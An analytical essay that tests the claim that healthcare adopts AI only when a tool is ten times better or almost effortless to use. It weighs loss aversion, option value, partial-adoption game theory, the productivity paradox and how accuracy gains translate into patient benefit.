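# Does healthcare adopt AI only when it is ten times better or almost effortless to use?

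## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to do part of the work of medical care, such as reading scans, predicting which patients will deteriorate, suggesting diagnoses or drafting clinical notes. Hospitals and clinics have adopted it unevenly. Some tools reached thousands of doctors within two or three years, while others did well in a pilot and then disappeared. Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a literature review for a meeting of the American Medical Association, estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach lasting use and that only 15 to 25% of clinical departments get past evaluation into routine use.

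According to a common explanation, medicine adopts a new tool only if it is about ten times better than what it replaces or takes clinicians almost no effort to use. These two conditions come from different people, who mostly disagree with each other.

### The tenfold rule

*Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (Gourville, 2006) credits the tenfold rule to Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel. The rule is that an innovation must offer benefits ten times better than existing alternatives to transform an industry rapidly. Gourville's own argument is a separate one, about how buyers and sellers each overrate what they already have. Gourville's examples of the rule are all medical: MRI over X-rays, angioplasty (opening a blocked artery from inside with a small balloon) over bypass surgery, and psychiatric drugs over frontal lobotomies. Gourville gives no measure on which any of these was ten times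 better. Two of the three also never fully replaced the older method, since doctors still order X-rays and surgeons still perform bypasses.

Grove may have been referring to the size of a shock to a company, not the quality of a product. SDM Magazine, a trade publication, describes his "10x change" as a market disruption ten times larger than the changes a business is used to. The start-up version comes from the investor Peter Thiel, whose advice to founders Fortune (2014) summarised as not to bother launching a technology unless it is "10X" better. In the notes on Thiel's book at sive.rs, the requirement is a tenfold lead over the closest substitute "in some important dimension", and the reward is a monopoly. Many products spread widely without creating a monopoly, so the rule could be wrong about hospitals even if Thiel is right about start-ups.

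Daisy Wolf and Vijay Pande, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the rule to healthcare in *Where Will AI Have the Biggest Impact?* (2023). They note that healthcare makes up a fifth of the American economy, yet only one of the hundred largest public software companies serves it, because the industry is reluctant to burden its IT teams or train burned-out staff on new systems. They write that any new technology must be ten times better to displace the last one, and that "marginal improvements aren't worth the effort." In their view, ordinary business software struggled to clear that bar, but "AI clears it easily."

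The 2023 essay offers no measurement of a tenfold improvement. Its clinical examples are that AI can pass the medical licensing exam and read an X-ray as well as a radiologist, which is parity with clinicians. The large gain it describes seems to be in price and supply, from AI "people" who answer the phones, schedule visits and fight medical bills for far less than staff cost. *Infinite Healthcare* (Rughani, Rhee and Yoo, 2026), a later a16z essay, makes that case openly, arguing that the cost and availability of clinicians have always limited care and that AI lifts the limit. The 2023 essay also says that AI that acts like a person spares the buyer from training anyone on new software. Part of the claimed tenfold improvement is therefore a reduction in effort, which is the other half of the rule, and any fair test has to separate the two.

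The firm also has money at stake. Wolf and Pande close by promising to keep investing, and in June 2025 a16z led a $300 million funding round for Abridge (2025), which sells ambient scribes, AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Pande has since announced his departure from the firm in *A Personal Update*. The essay gives no numbers to support "easily", and the firm's financial interest is a reason to want them, though it doesn't make the claim false.

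### The friction view

Many of the people who install these tools think adoption depends mainly on how a tool fits into clinical work, not on how capable it is. Thomas Kingsley, a physician who directs applied AI at UCLA Health, said in MDLinx's *AI tools that died once they met the reality of clinical workflow* (2026) that a perfectly accurate model that adds 30 seconds per patient "will quietly die on the vine." Roupen Odabashian, a cancer doctor in training, sets the limit at three extra clicks. In *Physicians Aren't Resisting AI, They're Resisting Workflow Disruption*, Odabashian tells founders to compare their products with the current way of working instead of with physicians' accuracy. Christopher Longhurst of UC San Diego Health told This Week Health that the model accounts for "20 or 25 percent of the outcome", with the rest coming from redesigning the work and teaching people.

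The view is older than the current wave of AI. The informatics researcher David Bates and colleagues drew up ten commandments for clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice, alerts or defaults about a particular patient. *The Need for Clinical Decision Support Integrated with the Electronic Health Record* reprints the list, which begins with "Speed is Everything" and includes "Fit into the User's Workflow" soon after.

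These experienced people agree with one another, but their evidence is mostly testimony. Longhurst's percentage is an estimate. Odabashian points out that 47% of health systems are assessing agentic AI (software that carries out several steps by itself) while 3% use it in live work, and calls the gap a design problem. The gap could as easily be a matter of timing, since organisations assess software before they install it. People whose job is implementation also have a mild incentive to conclude that implementation is what matters.

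### What the tool has to fit into

In an ordinary clinic visit, a receptionist checks the patient in, and a nurse measures blood pressure and goes through the medication list. The doctor skims the chart, talks to the patient, examines them, orders tests or drugs and writes a note. Afterwards a coder turns the note into a bill, the insurer may require approval before paying for a treatment, and someone answers the patient's messages. These steps, and the people and software that carry them out, make up the workflow. Nearly all of it passes through the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read and write patients' records and place orders. Kingsley's 30 seconds add up to ten minutes a day for a doctor who sees twenty patients. The official description of a workflow is often wrong. Speakers from UC San Diego Health advised colleagues to watch frontline staff do the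 whole process, including on understaffed days, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

In most consumer markets, the person who buys a product also uses it and benefits from it. Hospitals split these roles. Executives often choose the tool and the organisation pays for it, while doctors or nurses use it. The benefit may go to a patient, an insurer or the billing office. An opinion piece in Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) cites a survey in which 65% of primary care physicians had little or no say in selecting the AI tools for their practices.

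The EHR separated the work from the benefit, since doctors did the typing and other people got the data, yet it still spread. Robert Wachter, who chairs the Department of Medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described what it did to doctors' notes in Medical Economics' *Are AI scribes the first tech physicians actually like?* (2026). Once notes were electronic, employers, Medicare, private insurers and malpractice lawyers could all demand extra content, and the notes filled with checkboxes. With AI scribes, by contrast, the hospital pays and the doctor gets the relief. Wachter thinks the hospital roughly breaks even on time saved and gains on retention, because replacing a primary care doctor can cost something like a million dollars.

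### Measuring accuracy

"Better" in this field usually means more accurate, and accuracy has several measures. Suppose a model screens 1,000 hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 50 of them have it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis that the model flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 40 and misses 10. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it correctly leaves unflagged. At 90% specificity, it raises 95 false alarms among the other 950. Staff would therefore get 135 alerts, about seven in ten of them false, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity both look respectable.

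The AUC summarises how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It covers every possible alarm threshold, whereas a ward uses only the one its hospital picked.

The sepsis model from Epic, a large EHR vendor, shows that accuracy figures are a poor guide to use. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recount that an early version looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was partly detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Version 2 reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 in a 2026 study across several centres. *The Adoption Gap as architecture, not Behavior* nonetheless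 includes the model among the twelve deployments it re-examines, and argues that clinicians can still acknowledge an accurate model's alerts only to dismiss them.

### Stages of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate adoption, a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the spread of adoption. They also stress the difference between having a tool and using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

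For a hospital tool, the word "adoption" has to cover at least five events: the organisation buys the tool, the IT department switches it on, a clinician opens it, the clinician acts on what it produces, and the organisation rearranges staffing, schedules or responsibilities around it. The last step often never happens. Factories also had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. Productivity gains barely showed for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, and they arrived once owners had redesigned the factory floor.

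How fully UCSF has adopted its ambient scribe depends on which stage of adoption is measured. The hospital has bought the scribe and given all of its 3,000 to 4,000 doctors access. About 70% use it, and about 90% of those say they love it. Yet Wachter says it saves less time than people expected, and he would not want the hospital to turn every saved minute into more appointments. The scribe has succeeded in getting doctors to use it, but it has changed the clinic's day rather little so far.

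The stages need not come in order, either. Beger, in *The Adoption Problem Is Solved*, puts the market penetration of OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that clinicians consult for medical answers, at 65% without any formal procurement by hospitals. So a claim that hospitals have or haven't adopted AI means little unless it specifies the stage.

### Ten times better at what?

The tenfold half of the claim has a similar gap, because it doesn't specify what must be ten times better. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* describes a randomised trial in which doctors using a scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The comparison group, which had no scribe, also got faster, by 18 seconds. A tenfold improvement would have cut the time per note to 27 seconds, so one of the most popular kinds of clinical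 AI falls far short on writing time. A defender of the claim could answer that the real gain is in eye contact with patients or evenings free of paperwork, and might be right. But if defenders can choose the measure after seeing which tools succeeded, no result could count against the claim. Accuracy also has a ceiling, since no tool can find ten times as many cases as a test that already finds 90% of them, though it could in principle miss a tenth as many.

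"Almost effortless" here means that a tool adds very little friction, which includes the time, clicks, attention and retraining it requires and any disruption to colleagues. UCSF's doctors have to learn to use the scribe, sync a phone with the EHR, ask each patient for consent and speak their examination findings aloud. Wachter says the training and change involved are not massive but are "not zero."

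With the measure and the stage fixed in advance, the claim breaks into parts that evidence can reach:

- **A tenfold gain is necessary.** Widespread use of tools that are only modestly better would refute this.
- **A tenfold gain is sufficient.** A tool with a tenfold lead on something clinicians care about, sitting unused, would refute it.
- **Near-zero friction is necessary.** The EHR is already an awkward case.
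- **Near-zero friction is sufficient.** Effortless tools that clinicians ignore would refute it.
- **There are no other routes.** Gourville names several candidates. Canada got people to use a dollar coin by withdrawing the dollar bill, and Medicare can push a treatment by paying for it. A seller can also look for users who have no old habit to give up.

The popular version of the claim joins its two conditions with "or", which makes it harder to refute than either condition alone. A counterexample would be a tool that spread even though it was only modestly better and took real effort to use. To explain why such a tool spread, Halle Tecco, a digital health investor who teaches at Columbia Business School, would look at incentives, trust and accountability, which are not part of the rule.

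### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theories of adoption explain why people might demand a large gain before they switch, but they can't establish that hospitals require a tenfold one. Decision analysis puts values on right and wrong answers to work out how much a gain in accuracy is worth to patients, and therefore whether clinicians who ignore a slightly better model are being stubborn or sensible.

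The history of medical technology is the best place to test whether a technology must be far better or almost effortless to be adopted, because one well-documented case of a modest, laborious improvement that became standard is strong evidence against a strict rule. Hindsight can distort that history, since successful inventions leave better records than failures and people tend to exaggerate their early advantages later. Natural experiments can show whether laws and payments also drive adoption. When a law or payment changes for some hospitals but not others, the technology stays the same, so a jump in use can't be due to a better product.

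Experiments are needed to test whether accuracy or ease of use is enough to make clinicians adopt a tool. Researchers can show clinicians advice of known quality and count how often they follow it, though these studies usually use written cases, without the time pressure of a clinic. They can test the effect of effort more directly by keeping the advice identical and changing only the work needed to use it, for instance by removing a click or altering a default. If behaviour changes, the difference in effort caused it. Randomised trials in patient care can test whether the tools clinicians do use leave patients better off or are merely convenient.

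Observing installed systems is the main way to study the later stages, acting on the output and reorganising the work. Its weakness is that the hospitals with good results are unusual. The Digital Medicine Society found that they had dedicated implementation teams, connected data and leaders willing to absorb the cost of failed pilots. Surveys cover everyone else and show how common use is and what reasons people give for it. But a doctor who reports using AI may have tried it only once, months ago, and the reason a person gives for not using a tool isn't always the real one.

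## Theories of when people switch

Much of the research on why people take up new technology goes back to *Diffusion of Innovations*, a 1962 book by the communications scholar Everett Rogers. Rogers thought that how potential users see five attributes of an innovation largely explains how fast it spreads. Relative advantage is how much better the innovation seems than what it would replace. Compatibility is how well it fits people's habits, values and needs, and complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. Trialability is whether people can try it on a small scale first. Observability is whether they can see the results other users get.

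The popular claim about medicine leaves out trialability and observability, and clinical tools differ a lot on both. A doctor can try a free chatbot on one question, but a hospital can't test an EHR by installing a small part of it. The benefit of a sepsis alert is hard to observe because a patient saved by early antibiotics looks much like one who was never going to deteriorate.

Rogers set no thresholds, so his theory doesn't predict whether a tool that is twice as good will spread. Gourville objects that Rogers assumes people judge relative advantage without bias, and from there he comes closer to setting a threshold.

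### Gourville's ninefold gap

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an option against a reference point, usually what they already have. They count anything better as a gain and anything worse as a loss, and they give losses more weight than gains of the same size. This is called loss aversion, and the factor by which losses count for more is the loss weighting.

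Gourville draws on several kinds of evidence to estimate how much more heavily people weigh losses than gains. Most people refuse an even bet to win or lose $100, and accept only when the possible win is two to three times the possible loss. In an experiment by the economist Richard Thaler and colleagues, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted $7.12 on average to part with it, while people without one valued it at $3.12. Jack Knetsch, another economist, let students choose between a mug and a large chocolate bar, and they split 56% to 44%. When he instead gave each student one of the two and later offered a swap, only about one in ten accepted. Gourville settles on a factor of about three. The bias also seems to grow with time, from a factor of about two soon after people acquire something to about four later, so a surgeon's twenty-year-old habits may be harder to change than a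 trainee's.

Gourville applies the same reasoning to developers. After months or years of work on a product, they treat it as normal and see its absence as a defect. He concludes that they also overvalue it threefold, but cites no study that measured this in developers.

Multiplying the two factors of three gives the "9x effect", a nine-to-one mismatch between what developers think people want and what people actually want. If a tool saves a doctor 6 minutes a day but adds 3 minutes of new work, a neutral observer sees a gain twice as large as the loss. The doctor triples the loss and compares a gain of 6 with a loss of 9, a ratio of two thirds. The developer triples the gain and compares 18 with 3, a ratio of six, which is nine times the doctor's.

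The ninefold gap is therefore between the developer's and the doctor's opinions of the same tool, and neither needs the tool to be nine times better. The doctor would accept it once it saved more than 9 minutes, which is 50% more than it saves now. The developer's enthusiasm doesn't change that threshold, but it helps explain why companies launch so many products that fall short of it. Grove's separate tenfold rule appears later in the same article, which makes the two numbers easy to confuse.

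### Four kinds of product

Gourville sorts innovations by how much they improve on the old product and how much they require people to change their behaviour.

| | Little change in behaviour | Much change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Small improvement** | Easy sells, such as toothbrushes with angled heads | Sure failures, such as the Dvorak keyboard, which is slightly faster to type on but means relearning how to type |
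| **Large improvement** | Smash hits, such as Google's search engine in 2000 | Long hauls, such as the mobile phone |

The grid differs from the popular claim in its bottom right corner, where a large improvement that requires a lot of effort from its users can still succeed, but slowly. Effort therefore affects how long adoption takes as well as whether it happens. An "easy sell" also spreads, even though it benefits its buyers only to a limited extent.

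Gourville's best illustration compares two products from the late 1990s, the TiVo recorder and the DVD player. TiVo could pause live television and was good at recording programmes, which video recorders did badly. The DVD player mostly did what a video recorder did, but it fitted how people already watched films. By the end of 2005, Americans had bought more than 80 million DVD players and 4 million TiVos. Price and marketing presumably also affected sales, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort.

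A tenfold improvement is one of several strategies in the article, and Gourville calls such improvements rare. A company can be patient and keep enough money to survive a long wait. It can make the new product behave like the old one, as Toyota did with the Prius, a hybrid that people drive like any petrol car. It can also remove the old product, look for people who have no old habit to lose, or look for "believers", who value the benefit unusually highly or care little about what they would give up. Gourville's example is hydrogen cars on a small island, where nobody drives far from the one filling station. In healthcare, the people with no old habit might be the staff of a newly opened clinic that has no routines yet, and a believer might be a doctor who hates writing notes enough to put up with an awkward AI scribe.

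### The switching condition

Gourville never writes the argument as a formula, but it implies one. Let G be what the user gains, F the friction and λ (lambda) the loss weighting. The user switches if

G > λ × F

If the doctor weighs added work three times as heavily as saved time, the 3 minutes the tool adds count as 9. The doctor therefore turns it down, even though it saves 6 minutes and would free 3 minutes a day overall. Engineers could reverse the decision by increasing the saving by more than 3 minutes or by cutting the added work by just over 1 minute. If people weigh losses this heavily, developers should usually reduce friction before they increase benefits, which gives the friction view some theoretical support.

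The same condition does not support a tenfold requirement. Suppose a doctor spends 60 minutes a day on notes, and a tool saves 12 minutes but adds 3. The time saved is more than three times the time added, so the doctor switches and now spends 51 minutes, or 15% less. A tenfold improvement would cut the 60 minutes to 6.

If friction is zero, any gain is enough, and as friction grows, so does the required gain. The popular claim treats the two ends of this range as separate routes to adoption, but most clinical tools probably fall somewhere between them. Gain and friction are easy to compare when both are measured in minutes, but a doctor weighing extra clicks against one fewer missed cancer a year has no common unit.

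### One-off costs and the value of waiting

Some costs of switching come only once. Gourville lists fees, the time it takes to learn the new product, and the loss of things that work only with the old one, such as a shelf of videotapes. If the one-off cost is K and the doctor expects to use the tool for N days, the condition becomes

N × G > λ × (N × F + K)

If the tool that saves 12 minutes a day and adds 3 also needs two hours of training, a doctor who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains will take 120 working days, about half a year, to feel ahead. For that doctor, the daily gain feels like 3 minutes and the training like 360. A doctor who weighed gains and losses equally would recover the two hours in 14 working days. If the first doctor expects the hospital to change its software again within the half year, they have a reason to skip the training.

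Hospitals face larger one-off costs and usually can't get the money back. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explain in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that a buyer who could postpone an irreversible purchase but buys now gives up the chance to learn more first. The purchase therefore has to be worth more than its cost by at least the value of waiting.

Suppose a hospital can install a tool for $1 million, and the tool will be obsolete in five years. Over that time, it is equally likely to work well and bring benefits worth $1.8 million, or work badly and bring only $0.4 million. The average benefit is $1.1 million, so buying now yields an expected profit of $100,000. If the hospital instead waits a year to see how the tool works elsewhere, it can buy only in the good case. It then gets four years of benefits, worth $1.44 million, for a profit of $440,000. Because the good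 case has a 50% chance, the expected profit from waiting is $220,000, more than twice that from buying now. If the benefit in the bad case stays at $0.4 million, buying now becomes the better choice only when the average benefit exceeds $1.7 million, or 1.7 times the cost.

As this example shows, hospitals can demand much more than a bare improvement, though far less than a tenfold one, for ordinary financial reasons, without being irrational or afraid of computers. Waiting is less valuable when a buyer can back out at little cost, which favours a monthly subscription that one department can cancel. It is more valuable when next year's version will be much better, so rapid progress in AI gives hospitals a reason to delay. If every hospital waits for others to go first, however, none of them learns anything.

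### How strong is loss aversion?

Gourville's factor of three now looks high. Tversky and Kahneman estimated 2.25 in 1992. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (2024), Brown, Imai and colleagues pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and got an average of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites two earlier reviews with lower figures. The figure was 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model, across 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, and 1.31 across 17 studies of financial lotteries. People also vary, and in representative surveys of about 3,000 Americans, roughly half were willing to take gambles that lose money on average.

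The correction changes the worked example. With a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955, the 3 added minutes count as 5.9, so the doctor narrowly accepts the tool that saves 6. At the top of the interval, they count as 6.3, and the doctor narrowly refuses. If developers had the same bias as buyers, the ninefold mismatch would shrink to just under fourfold. Loss aversion still supports the direction of Gourville's argument, but not a demanding universal threshold. Choices about bets and brands differ from those in a busy clinic, though, where an extra minute delays every later patient and may count for more than its length suggests.

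### Who does the weighing in a hospital?

Gourville's theory is about consumers. In a hospital, the buyer, user and beneficiary may be different people or organisations, which can be enough to stop a worthwhile purchase. Interviewed in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Transform Health Care* (Colliver, 2023), Wachter said American medicine computerised so late partly because the hospital or doctor had to pay for the computer while some of the economic benefit went to the insurance company.

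The switching condition still works if it is applied separately to each person involved. An executive values the money saved and staff retained but doesn't have to click through the tool, while the doctor who does may get none of the savings. Hospitals therefore buy tools that nobody uses when only the executive benefits on balance, and doctors use tools the hospital never bought when only they do. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contrasts installing a sepsis model with consulting a chatbot. To install the model, a hospital's medical director sits through long meetings, pays millions of dollars, hires IT experts and sends doctors to training. To use a chatbot, a doctor types in a treatment plan and asks whether it contains any red flags.

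An institution may also put a low value on better care. Wachter said in Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026) that UCSF had about 20 people analysing its data, out of perhaps 30,000 staff, while the Atlanta Braves baseball team had about 20 out of 500. He said this was because a team is wholly accountable for winning, whereas a hospital's accountability for perfect care is "a little wimpy." If he is right, a tool could be ten times better for patients and still offer only a modest gain to the organisation paying for it.

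### Ercole's partial adoption trap

A tool's value to one doctor can depend on what colleagues do with it. The calculations so far leave this out because they treat each person as deciding alone. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models this dependence with evolutionary game theory, which tracks how behaviour spreads as people copy whoever is doing better. Its running example is the ambient scribe, which the English health service plans to introduce nationally in the hope of meeting a target of raising efficiency by 2% a year.

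Doctors in the model choose among three strategies. Genuine adoption means reorganising work around the tool, for instance by changing how long appointments last. Partial adoption means using the tool for its immediate private benefit and leaving the rest of the day as it was. Rejection means not using it. The payoffs are:

- **Genuine adoption:** b_G − c + αΦ(e)
- **Partial adoption:** b_P − c_P
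- **Rejection:** 0

The b terms are the direct private benefits, c is the cost of reorganising and c_P is the cost of partial use. Φ(e) is the benefit to the whole system, such as shorter waiting lists, and α is the share of it that reaches each doctor. Ercole assumes that partial use has a lower cost than reorganising, brings a larger immediate benefit and is worth its cost.

The system-wide benefit depends on the level of effective adoption, e, which is the share of genuine adopters plus a fraction of the share of partial adopters. If 20% of doctors have reorganised their work, the other 80% are partial adopters and each partial adopter counts for a quarter, e is 40%. Below a threshold, the system-wide benefit is close to zero. For example, a booking system can't run on new appointment lengths for only one doctor in ten. Above the threshold, the benefit rises quickly towards its maximum.

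In an invented example, partial use saves a doctor 4 minutes a day but takes 1, for a net gain of 3. Reorganising saves 2 minutes directly and takes 6, but saves another 10 once the whole clinic has done it. A doctor who reorganises alone therefore loses 4 minutes a day, while each doctor gains 6 if everyone reorganises. Both partial use and full reorganisation are stable, because no doctor gains by being the only one to change. The tipping point comes when the system-wide benefit reaches 7 of its possible 10 minutes, because reorganising then gives the same net gain as partial use.

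Reducing friction can help or hinder reorganisation, depending on which friction a hospital removes. If partial use takes half a minute instead of a whole one, its net gain rises to 3.5, and the system-wide benefit has to reach 7.5 before reorganising can compete. Easier partial use gets everyone using the tool but makes it harder to move them on to the next stage. If the hospital instead cuts the time reorganising takes from 6 minutes to 4, the tipping point falls to 5.

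According to Ercole, most of the difficulty of reorganising comes from the systems and staff around the doctor. Doctors learn to use a scribe within a few sessions, but a doctor who has committed to seeing more patients still has to work with a booking system built on the old template and staff who treat the new schedule as an exception. These difficulties ease only when enough colleagues change too, so Ercole recommends introducing tools to whole clinical teams instead of to scattered volunteers.

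Doctors also have to believe they will share in the gains. The organisation can promise them a share and then keep it for itself, and the temptation to do so grows with the gains. Doctors who expect this don't reorganise, so the gains that might change their minds never appear. Their worry is realistic. Wachter told Tradeoffs that a hospital might use the minutes a scribe saves to add one patient to each doctor's daily schedule.

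The model is not fitted to data, and Ercole leaves measuring the threshold and the other quantities to later work. It therefore shows that a trap is possible, but not that any hospital is in one. Some of its conclusions also follow closely from its assumptions. For example, it assumes that partial adopters receive none of the system-wide benefit, though a better-run clinic would probably make their days easier too. If they received the same share as everyone else, reorganising at its initial cost would never be better than partial use, and the good outcome would be unstable from the start. Ercole also finds that the most valuable technologies are the hardest to adopt fully, but the model largely assumes this by giving tools that change whole systems higher thresholds and higher costs. Ercole proposes testing whether tools with more value to the system end up in shallower use. Counting users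 would not show this, because a clinic full of partial adopters has a usage rate of 100%.

### The productivity paradox

Economists have seen something like Ercole's trap across whole economies. James Watt's steam engine was in use in the 1780s, but its effect on the British economy was imperceptible until the 1830s, as Wladawsky-Berger (2023) recounts. American labour productivity grew by only 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while businesses were installing many computers, and by more than 2.5% a year after that. In 1993 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson named this delay the productivity paradox of information technology. The usual explanation is that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after people have improved it and reorganised their work around it.

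By about 2019, more than nine in ten American hospitals had electronic health records. Medication errors fell, but the evidence that productivity rose is mixed, partly because doctors spent more time on documentation and messages from patients.

Brynjolfsson and Wachter (2023), in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Deliver on Its Promise in Health Care?*, argue that generative AI may shorten the delay. People need no special training to use it, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. It runs on computers that hospitals already own, whereas the EHR required new hardware and a wholesale change in how people worked. EHR vendors are adding it to their own products, it improves quickly, and hospital leaders have learned from adopting the EHR. They expected the first successes in paperwork, such as clinical notes, bills and requests for insurers' approval. They thought a process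 that might have taken decades could take 5 to 10 years.

Most of these reasons explain why people would start using AI quickly. The paradox is about the next stage, when an organisation has to change, and the arguments about that stage are weaker. Leaders who have learned from the EHR will make fewer mistakes, but Wachter himself told Tradeoffs in 2026 that most health care leaders are "not super up to speed with AI" and that adoption would be slow and bumpy. The ChatGPT figure is also less impressive than it looks, because the first 100 million users were curious early adopters and the next 100 million took roughly another year, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

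Other economists have been more cautious. Baily and Kane (2025) describe strong resistance to change in health care and think the full benefits may take many years, though they cite an estimate that AI could raise the sector's productivity by 5 to 10%. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) found that AI's effect on productivity across the economy had so far been minimal, as expected while adoption was low, but could be quite large within the decade. The forecast of 5 to 10 years ends between 2028 and 2033, so it is too early to judge. The AI scribe, the most visible early success, cuts documentation time by about 5 to 10% in one study that Tradeoffs mentions.

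### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delay to last decades. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, whose effects may be profound but arrive only as fast as people and institutions can change. They expect the slowest change where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of prediction software for consequential decisions about individuals, such as assessing insurance or criminal risk. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a more complex model will fail, and regulators such as the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforce caution.

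AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. The forecasters cite a survey in which 76% of respondents used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one forecaster, a doctor in the San Francisco area, says the figure feels right. But the survey covered only doctors who already used general-purpose language models, so it can't give the share among all doctors. A hospital pathologist's essay, reposted by beSpacific as *AI Is Taking Over Hospitals*, is better evidence for their view. The pathologist still carries a pager and sends faxes, yet has lost count of the generative AI products the hospital has offered its staff, none of which the FDA has approved for medical use. Institutions can evidently move fast when they want to, at least in making medical software available to staff.

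Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish having a tool from using it, and argue that what people use it for also matters. *AI as Normal Technology* notes that an American Medical Association survey, which found that most doctors used AI, counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The rate may have changed a good deal since then.

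*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, accepts that institutions are slow but argues that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted." That seems right about how powerful AI will become. But hospitals are institutions, so on the narrower question of what hospitals adopt, the critique concedes most of what Narayanan and Kapoor need. It also disputes their comparison of AI with the personal computer, and compares AI instead with search engines and smartphones, which spread in years. A chatbot on a doctor's phone does resemble a search engine, but adopting a system that changes who reads scans and who is responsible for the result is more like the factory redesigns that electricity required.

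The two sides are partly describing different stages of adoption, and both could be right. Private use of chatbots can spread in months while the reorganisation of clinics takes decades. Ercole's model would produce roughly this pattern. The two sides still disagree about whether greater capability can remove the obstacles to reorganising. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) repeats the claim that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than capability will. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) allows that a discontinuity, such as AI that rapidly improves itself, could overturn the framework.

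AI Futures Project thinks the obstacles are already shrinking, because a general and somewhat humanlike AI fits into existing work as an assistant would. If so, making a tool more capable can also reduce the friction of using it, and healthcare would not have to choose between a tool that is ten times better and one that is almost effortless to use. But some of the friction in a hospital doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. Wachter told Tradeoffs that when no doctor signs the note, nobody really knows how to bill for the work or whom to sue.

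## What a gain in accuracy is worth in a clinic

Whether clinicians switch tools depends on the size of the gain, which vendors of diagnostic and predictive tools usually describe in terms of accuracy. Patients tend to benefit much less than the accuracy figures suggest, because a correct prediction helps a patient only if several later steps also go right.

### From a correct flag to a healthier patient

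A patient benefits from a predictive tool only if all of the following happen:

1. The patient has the condition.
2. The tool flags it.
3. A clinician sees the flag.
4. The clinician decides to act on it.
5. The staff, bed or equipment needed to act is available.
6. The action helps.

The share of patients who benefit is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each given the ones before it. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are ill, with a tool that has 80% sensitivity. The tool flags 16 of the 20. Clinicians see 90% of the flags, are willing to act on 70% of the flags they see, and have the capacity to do so for 80% of those. They therefore act on only about half the flags, so about 8 ill patients get treatment. If treatment helps one in five, 1.6 of the 1,000 patients benefit.

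Suppose the vendor raises sensitivity to 85%. The tool then finds one more ill patient per 1,000 screened. That patient has a one in two chance of getting treatment and, if treated, a one in five chance of being helped. The improvement therefore helps one more patient in every 10,000 the hospital screens.

| Change | Ill patients flagged | Patients who benefit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 1.6 | – |
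| Sensitivity rises from 80% to 85% | 17 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Misses fall tenfold, from 20% to 2% | 19.6 | 1.96 | 0.36 |
| Clinicians act on all flags instead of half | 16 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Doubling the share of flags that clinicians act on helps more than four times as many extra patients as cutting missed cases tenfold. A hospital could match the benefit of the tenfold cut by getting clinicians to act on 61% of flags instead of 50%.

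However, acting on every flag would also double the number of needless responses from 49 to 98, because at 90% specificity the tool flags 98 healthy patients. A tenfold cut in false alarms might therefore do more good than a tenfold cut in misses. Staff would get about 26 flags instead of 114, and 16 of the 26 would be correct. If that persuaded them to act on every flag, the number of patients who benefit would double to 3.2. Better accuracy can therefore improve the later steps as well as the second, but only if clinicians respond to it.

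Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, point out that a tool can prevent at most as many bad outcomes as it has true positives. If one model correctly flags 100 patients, another flags 80, and the treatment works half the time, acting on their flags would prevent 50 and 40 bad outcomes. This comparison assumes that treatment works equally well for everyone. Two models with the same sensitivity could each flag 100 of 200 high-risk patients, but one might flag those too ill to respond to treatment while the other flags those whom treatment can still save, which would make the second far more valuable to patients.

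### The ceiling on finding more patients

If the current method finds 80% of ill patients, even a perfect tool can find only 1.25 times as many (1 divided by the current sensitivity of 0.8). A new tool can find ten times as many only if the current method finds no more than one in ten, which may happen with a neglected disease but not with one that doctors already look for.

For most established tests, then, a tenfold gain is possible only in errors, time or cost. In the example above, a tenfold cut in errors raises the number of patients who benefit by only 22.5%. Gains in time and cost aren't limited in this way. A tool that let one nurse follow up ten times as many flags could remove a capacity shortage that no gain in sensitivity would fix.

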